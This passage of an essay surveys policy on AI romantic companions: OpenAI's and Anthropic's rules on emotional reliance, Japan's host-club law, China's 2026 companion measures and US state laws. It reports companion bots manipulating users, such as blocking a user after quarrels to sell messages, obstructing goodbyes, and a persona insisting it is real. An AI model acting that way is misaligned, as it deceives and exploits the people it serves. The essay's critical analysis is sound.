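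Every rule in the Spec has a level of authority. OpenAI placed the ban on erotica at the "system" level, so the company can lift it for particular products or age groups, but app developers and users can't. It placed another rule, "Respect real-world ties", at the "root" level, which nobody, including OpenAI, can override in a conversation. That rule bars the assistant from any relationship that undermines the user's "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". Adult mode would therefore have lifted the ban on erotica and left the rule about relationships in force. OpenAI evidently thought that sexual content was acceptable for some users but that the assistant shouldn't isolate anyone.

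The Spec does not forbid romance. In another example, a user confesses to developing romantic feelings for the assistant and asks whether that is okay. The approved reply warmly says yes, as long as the feelings don't affect the user's real-life relationships or make them withdraw from what matters. In the reply that breaks the rule, the assistant returns the feelings and says it sees the user "like they never could", where "they" means other people.

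This rule is sensible for an assistant that someone happens to fall in love with, but it gives less help to a company that sells a romantic companion. OpenAI writes of users who "may perceive the assistant as a type of companion", as if companionship were something users bring to the product. A girlfriend app has to decide whether the character may say "I love you" back, and the approved reply avoids the question. The rule also calls for a comparison over time, but a model mostly has only what the user types. It can avoid disparaging the user's friends, but it can't easily tell whether he wants to see them less than he used to. Nor does the rule settle how close a companion may become to an 85-year-old widow with no surviving friends, because she has few ties for it to undermine.

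### Measuring emotional reliance

On the same day as that Spec, OpenAI published its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to the report that accompanied the model. The addendum treats emotional reliance as a safety problem and reports test results for it. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update it released on October 3, and estimated that the update cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%.

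OpenAI tested for emotional reliance by having a language model grade whether ChatGPT's replies followed the company's policy on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT. The share of replies that did rose from 50.7% for the version of August 15, 2025 to 97.6% for the version of October 3. OpenAI lists emotional reliance in its table of results alongside categories such as extremism and self-harm.

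The improvement is large, but OpenAI notes that the error rates do not represent average use, so the 49% doesn't mean that half of ChatGPT's ordinary replies encouraged dependence. The test also depends on OpenAI's own policy and on a grader that may miss the same problems the model does. Independent researchers could check the grader by having people outside the company rate a sample of the same replies.

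More importantly, the test measures what ChatGPT writes, not how it affects the people reading it. A user can become dependent on a companion that never says anything possessive, because it is kind and always available. He might even trust it more for telling him to call his sister. So policy violations could fall without any change in how many users are dependent. To find out whether dependence had changed, OpenAI, which has more of the necessary data than anyone else, would have to follow the same users for some months.

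### The Model Spec of October 2026

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Spec under five values (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). A model should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, support human agency, and act with care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation. OpenAI also added new defaults for supporting human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz's detailed comparison with the earlier text, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), finds the levels of authority essentially unchanged and the new Spec similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

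The passage most relevant to companions is about what people would want on reflection. OpenAI asks the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, to consequences they have overlooked, or to a chance to think more carefully. For example, if someone wants to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it. But OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", and tells the model not to treat its prediction of what a user will decide as a decision the user has already made.

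This is close to aligning the model to the user's considered preferences, except that the model may only help him reflect and may not act on the conclusion for him. Under that limit, a companion could ask, "You said you wanted to be asleep by midnight. Do you still?" but could not pretend to be tired to get him off the phone.

An angry email is an easy case, though, because the user can see the consequences by the next morning. A romance unfolds over hundreds of harmless evenings, and the user may never reach a natural point to stop and reconsider. The companion has to raise the subject for the user to reflect, but doing so every night would be nagging. Mowshowitz complains more generally that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases. An example about a companion that a user has loved for a year would have been more useful.

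### Microsoft and Anthropic

Microsoft took the simplest position. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads its AI division, said in October 2025, shortly after Altman's announcement, that Microsoft would not provide erotic chatbots but other companies would. Microsoft can decide not to sell erotica without proving that it harms anyone. The decision settles little about intimacy, because a person can fall in love with an office assistant that never writes a sex scene.

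Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the principles and rules of action in OpenAI's Spec. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging. We go back to such a person because they add something to our lives, not because we feel compelled to. This standard rules out engagement as a target, so Chai's old method of training on whether the user replies would violate it.

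The constitution's test for reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks Claude for code may not want to learn programming, in which case relying on Claude is fine. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while helping the person find other support too. The family therapist's relationship with her AI partner would probably pass this test, and the relationship that the student compared to taking drugs would not. But neither of the constitution's two examples involves romance. As Kirk and colleagues warned, a partner has far more influence than a coding tool over what someone endorses, and Anthropic doesn't explain how to account for that influence.

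The constitution is firmer about honesty. A company that builds on Claude may give it another name and personality, but even in that persona, Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. Big sis Billie's "I'm REAL" would have broken this rule. The word "sincerely" allows for role-play, though Claude has to judge whether a question is part of the story.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, went further in October 2026. She called AI romantic partners "a terrible use of AI" and said Claude can never be anyone's manager, therapist or partner, Constantin reports. Amodei argued that social media had already replaced much face-to-face contact and that AI relationships would push people further apart. She wants AI to take over repetitive and isolating work so that people have more time for each other.

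"Never" is wrong as a description of what happens. *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) describes Vera, an unemployed 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts whose partner is a customized Claude called Theodore. She first used AI for small things such as counting the calories in her dogs' food, and said the romance "just kind of happened". She and Theodore confessed their love for each other in November 2025.

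Amodei's statement, read as a rule, is stricter than the constitution's test for reliance. If Vera has thought it over and is glad to have Theodore, the test gives Claude no obvious reason to end the relationship, but Amodei's rule does. Anthropic could hold both positions by not offering Claude as a partner while training it to treat people like Vera well when they make it one anyway. It would then have to tell Claude what treating her well involves, including whether Theodore may say that he loves her. If Anthropic enforced the stricter rule instead, Vera could recreate Theodore in Grok the same evening by copying in his description.

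## Laws on selling through affection: Japan's host clubs, China and the United States

OpenAI and Anthropic can rewrite their rules for companions whenever they like. Laws are harder to change, and they also bind companies that would prefer to have no rules. One of the clearest recent laws on selling through affection is Japan's, which deals with host clubs, bars where men entertain female customers.

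### Host clubs and the tab

In a host club, women pay for the company of well-groomed men, called hosts, who flirt with them over expensive drinks. Some customers spend tens of thousands of dollars in a night, according to The Star's *Intimate no more?* (2025). Many clubs have also let a customer run up a tab (*urikakekin*) and pay it the following month, so she can spend money she doesn't have while she feels loved. Unseen Japan's *New Law Would Restrict Japan’s Host Clubs From Pushing Customers Into Prostitution* describes hosts who pretended to be in a relationship with a customer to get her deeper into debt. Some hosts and managers then demanded that she pay it off through sex work. Scouts placed these women with sex businesses for a fee.

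Japan amended its law on nightlife businesses in May 2025, and most of the changes took effect on June 28. Japanese Law Translation's *Bill to Partially Amend the Act on Control and Improvement of Amusement*, an official outline, divides the new rules for clubs into two groups.

The first group bans lying about prices, serving drinks the customer hasn't ordered, and exploiting her romantic feelings to make her order. A police summary, Kagoshima Prefecture's *風俗営業等の規制及び業務の適正化に関する法律の一部改正* (2025), breaks the last into steps. The club knows the customer has romantic feelings for a member of staff, takes advantage of them by distressing her, and so gets her to order. A poster from the National Police Agency's *悪質ホストクラブ対策の法律ができました* campaign gives the example of a host telling a customer to order champagne if she doesn't want to break up. Tokyo Weekender adds the threat that she won't be allowed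 to see him again, and the claim that the club will demote him unless she spends more.

These rules carry no criminal penalty. A club that breaks them gets a warning and instructions to change, and can eventually lose its license. The second group bans intimidating a customer into ordering or paying, and using threats or enticement to make her earn the money through sex work. Violations carry up to six months in prison or a fine of 1 million yen. Sex businesses that pay scouts for referrals risk the same penalty. The Independent reports fines of up to 300 million yen for host clubs, but in the official outline that maximum is for companies that operate without a license or commit similar offenses, not for a host's emotional blackmail.

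According to the police summary, the law is narrower than the ban on fake romance that some press reports describe. A host apparently breaks no rule if he falsely tells a customer he adores her and sells her champagne because she is happy, but he does break one if he makes her afraid of losing him in order to sell the next bottle. Clubs can still charge for company. They can also offer tabs, Unseen Japan notes, although the largest host club association in Kabukicho, Tokyo's main nightlife district, said its members would give them up voluntarily.

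Police took action against 143 people over malicious host club practices in 2025, 64 fewer than the year before, according to Jiji Press' *Fewer People Accused in Japan over Host Clubs in 2025* (2026). Administrative penalties fell by 64% to 251, and consultations with police about billing disputes fell by 15% to 2,369. The number of consultations is probably the best guide to how customers are doing, because it depends less on how actively police enforce the rules. The new rules applied for only half of 2025, so it is too early to say how well they work.

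### Trying the host rule on a chatbot

The law covers businesses with premises, so it doesn't apply to companion apps. But its steps are specific enough to compare with what the apps do. One woman Chen and Hiniker interviewed had an AI boyfriend who blocked her when they argued, and she had to pay for more messages to win him back. If the company knew she was in love and used the quarrel to sell messages, that would be very close to what the law now forbids hosts to do.

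The rule would miss many other practices. Replika's companions told users they missed them and offered lingerie pictures, which uses affection to sell but need not distress anyone. Jessie's "one more thing" took only 82 seconds of people's time and no money. The rule's knowledge requirement would also be hard to meet. A host knows what he is doing, but a company may have trained its model on sales data without noticing that the model had learned to act hurt just before the app asks for payment. A version for apps would have to cover behavior that a company could have discovered by testing its own product.

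### China's rules on dependence

China's rules target users' dependence, whether or not they buy anything. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued the Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction services on April 10, 2026, and they took effect on July 15. The law firm City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) translates all 32 articles into Japanese. The Measures apply to services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and communication, and that provide "sustained emotional interaction". They exempt customer service, work assistant, teaching and research tools that don't involve such interaction.

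Article 10 comes close to regulating the alignment target, because it bars providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or lead them into addiction or dependence. Article 8 prohibits excessively pandering to users to induce emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging their real relationships. It also prohibits psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their own interests. Buying champagne at a host club could be such a decision.

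Other articles set specific duties:

- *Reminders.* Users must know that they are dealing with AI. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, a pop-up or something equally noticeable must say so again. After every two hours of continuous use, the service must remind the user to watch the time.
- *Intervention.* Users have to supply an emergency contact or guardian where necessary. If someone is plainly at risk of suicide, or faces a serious financial loss, the provider must step in and notify that person.
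- *Exit.* When a user asks to leave, by a click, by voice or by typing a keyword, the service has to stop promptly. It may not obstruct the user by carrying on the conversation.
- *Closure.* A provider that ends its service must tell users beforehand if it can. The Measures don't say how long beforehand.
- *Data.* Users can copy and delete their chat records. The provider needs separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from the chats.

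The exit rule is the most precise of these, and anyone can check compliance by repeating the audit of goodbyes. Talkie did badly in that audit, and the rule now requires its Chinese version, Xingye, to let users leave.

Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative. They may offer adults a virtual partner, but not a sexual one, because Article 8 also forbids pornographic content.

A service with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must file a safety assessment with the provincial authorities, and app stores have to check for it. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* points out that the assessment has no category for emotional dependence, although the rules are mainly meant to prevent it. Where no other law sets a penalty, the highest fine is 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health has been harmed.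 An order to suspend the service would hurt a large company far more than either fine.

The official reasons concern mental health and social ties. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a survey of more than 8,500 minors, over 20% of whom said they only wanted to chat with AI and not with real people. It also quotes Wang Zhechen, a psychologist at Fudan University, as saying that children and older adults become attached to AI more easily because it is always available, endlessly patient and compliant. The survey is a good reason to restrict companions for minors, but it provides little evidence about a woman of 30, whom most of the same duties also protect or restrict.

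### What the companies did

Tencent removed the companion service from its chatbot Yuanbao on June 30. On July 15, ByteDance removed user-made personas from Doubao, and Alibaba removed them from Qwen. In March, Doubao had about 345 million monthly users and Qwen had about 166 million. Sixth Tone reports that Qwen's service closed immediately, while Doubao's users had until October 15 to move their data to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app.

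Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years and never got to say goodbye, according to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026). "It was like we were forced to be separated by our parents," she said. Other users uploaded their chat histories to different apps to try to bring their partners back.

The Measures didn't require this. An adult's AI boyfriend is still legal if it doesn't foster dependence and lets her leave. But companies couldn't be sure what a regulator would count as "sustained emotional interaction" or "excessive dependence", and personas were a side feature of general assistants that was easy to drop. So the companies removed companions when they could have tried to improve them. Sixth Tone adds that companies had already been tightening their companion services, mainly because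 of suggestive content, so the Measures may not be the only cause.

The closures also moved people toward Maoxiang, the app that had the jealous AI professor, which is built for attachment. Chinese media reported ByteDance as saying the app has its own anti-addiction system. Just Security found that Maoxiang's privacy policy was much weaker, at least on age, since it says only that the app "may" require users to verify their age. Smaller companion apps kept running too.

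### California and New York

California's law, which the governor signed in October 2025, responded to a similar concern. A legislative analysis, California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), describes the bill's aim as addressing "the emotional manipulation risks posed by companion chatbots". The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), does not ban emotional manipulation and mostly imposes duties related to disclosure, suicide and minors.

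The law covers any AI system that gives humanlike responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, and some video game characters and voice assistants. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, it probably includes general assistants with a memory. It would then cover ChatGPT when people use it as a partner, even though OpenAI never meant to sell it as one.

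An operator must give a clear notice that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. That rule might not have saved Bue, the retired chef who set out to meet Big sis Billie. A court would consider what a reasonable person would have believed, even though Bue had a history of stroke and confusion. The law also doesn't stop the character from contradicting the notice, as Billie did.

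Operators also need a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. Every three hours, they must remind users they know are minors to take a break. They must also take reasonable measures to prevent sexual images and suggestions for these users. From July 2027 they have to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. A rise will be hard to interpret, since it could mean that more users are in distress or that operators are better at detecting it. They don't have to report hours of use, failed attempts to quit or anything else about dependence.

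Someone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. At $1,000 each, thirty successful plaintiffs would cost a company about as much as China's largest fine. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) warned operators of "potentially steep damages" and told them to comply promptly. But a user who can't stop talking to a properly labeled companion with a good suicide protocol has no claim under this law.

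New York's law defines companions similarly. It requires them to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to help, and to remind all users, including adults, that they are talking to a computer. Whether such reminders help is disputed. Just Security describes both states' laws as working after the fact, through lawsuits, attorney general action, or penalties.

| | Japan (host clubs) | China | California | New York |
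|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Honesty* | No lying about prices | Users must know it is AI | Notice if a reasonable person would be misled | Notice at the start and every three hours |
| *Dependence* | No using a customer's love to distress her into ordering | No inducing emotional dependence; pop-up if signs appear; reminder every two hours | Break reminders for known minors only | Three-hour reminders, but no ban on inducing dependence |
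| *Refusal and exit* | No threats to make a customer order or pay | Service must stop when the user asks | No rule | No rule |
| *Welfare* | No pushing customers into sex work to pay | Intervention and a call to an emergency contact in a crisis | Suicide protocol and yearly report | Suicide detection and referral |

Newer American measures mostly follow the same pattern. Laws in Oregon and Washington that take effect on January 1, 2027 address manipulative tactics, such as reward loops and messages in which the companion acts abandoned, but only for minors. In California, a bill to amend the duties in SB 243 had passed the Senate and reached the Assembly's appropriations committee by early July 2026, according to the California Legislature's *SB300*. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test companion chatbots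 for safety. Nearly a year later, the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

### Advertising in a lover's voice

None of these laws deals specifically with a companion that recommends products. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) argues that consumer protection law should. Suppose a man tells his AI girlfriend that he slept badly. She says she hates to think of him lying awake, and mentions a brand of mattress that she has heard is wonderful. He doesn't know that the mattress company paid for the recommendation.

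Figueroa, a legal scholar at Durham University, starts from Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that each social setting has its own norms about how information may flow. People tell a doctor things they would not tell a salesman, and they expect the doctor not to tell a salesman either. A companion invites the user to talk as he would to someone who cares about him, so he reasonably takes what she says as part of the relationship. A hidden advertisement exploits this expectation. Figueroa would prohibit undisclosed promotion in such conversations and keep commercial talk clearly separate, even on free services. He concedes that the loss to any one user will usually look trivial, but thinks that across many users the practice would transfer a lot of money and corrupt the conversations.

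The argument is convincing for hidden advertising, such as the mattress example. A free app can still cover its costs with a banner beside the chat, which the user can recognize as an advertisement and ignore.

If the girlfriend's sentence were labelled "sponsored", the man would know who had paid for it, but he might still buy the mattress to please her. Host club customers already know that the host is selling champagne, and Japan restricted hosts' sales methods anyway. A ban on hidden promotion also doesn't cover a companion who openly sells herself, as Replika's did with the lingerie pictures. The host rule is the better model for those sales, particularly if it applied to any purchase that the character presents as proof of love.

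### Objections

*The terms are vague.* Before the Measures were final, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned that much would depend on whether they covered only AI companions or virtually all chatbots. The final text didn't settle this. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the Chinese legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) still find the core definitions unclear. They propose a general definition with a list of examples, and want regulators to consider a user's mental state as well as age when deciding who needs extra protection.

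Even the clause on dependence can be read in two ways. City-Yuwa's translation can mean that a provider breaks the rule only if it panders to users, makes them dependent and thereby damages their real relationships. Just Security treats dependence and damaged relationships as alternatives. On the first reading, the clause may not protect an 85-year-old widow with no surviving friends, because she has no relationships left to damage. On the second, a company might think it safer to refuse her.

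Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, explain why sharper definitions may not be enough. Some users become vulnerable only through months of conversation, so no list of vulnerable groups drawn up beforehand will include them. Companions are also useful because they are humanlike, and a language model can seem humanlike even if nobody designed it to. Lawmakers can avoid part of the problem by banning particular acts, as Japan did with threats to break up and China did with obstructing an exit, but companies will find tactics that aren't on the list. A vague duty covers those tactics, but in China it also led to Li losing her boyfriend.

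*Free speech.* In the United States, a general ban on emotional manipulation by chatbots would probably face a First Amendment challenge, since the state would be deciding what a character may say to an adult who wants to hear it, and some people enjoy a jealous lover in a story. American courts protect advertising less than other speech, and legislators can ban misleading advertisements, so a rule about what a companion says to make a sale would be easier to defend than a rule against clinginess. Disclosure rules are easier still to defend, which may help explain why the states began with them. Opponents of broader bans fear that the state would also use them to control political speech, as China does. The Chinese article that forbids manipulating users also forbids content contrary to "core socialist values".

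*Monitoring reduces privacy.* A provider can count two hours of use without reading anything, but to notice dependence or despair it has to analyze the conversations, which may be the most private thing a user writes. Suppose an app has a million users, 1% of whom are harmfully dependent, and a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 9,000 dependent users and 49,500 others, so about 85% of the warnings would go to users who aren't harmfully dependent. These numbers are invented, and a real detector may do worse, since the models Nguyen and colleagues tested failed to recognize compulsive return.

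A mistaken call to an emergency contact can do more harm than a mistaken pop-up, since it could reveal a woman's AI lover to her husband. The Measures reserve such calls for threats to life or serious financial loss, and the legal scholar Zhang Jiyu, quoted by Xinhua, favors supportive replies for lesser risks. That division is sensible, and companies could reduce the remaining risk by letting users name a friend or a doctor as the contact and telling that person only that the user may be in danger.

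*China wants more babies.* Many Chinese users suspect that the government's real concern is the birth rate. ABC News quotes Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer in Chengdu, as saying that the authorities ban any app that absorbs women so much that they don't have children. *China Is Cracking Down on AI Companions* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) cites reports in The Wall Street Journal and The Economist that concern about births was a core motive. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told the Journal that officials don't like the idea of chatbot relationships taking many people "out of the marriage market".

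The Measures don't mention births or marriage. They encourage companions for the elderly, which fits a concern for lonely people but would also fit a policy aimed at women of childbearing age. Even if the motive is bad, the right to leave a conversation is worth having, whether or not the user wants children. The motive matters more for the vague clauses, because an official who wants more marriages may treat any woman who is content with an AI boyfriend as a case of "dependence".

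Zhang (2026) argues in the opinion column *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void* that the rules address misuse only on the surface and that policymakers should look for ways to support people who seek comfort. Song wasn't especially attached to AI, but she knew nobody her own age in Chengdu when she moved there for her first job. She said she needed someone experienced who could put up with her, "and AI did the work".
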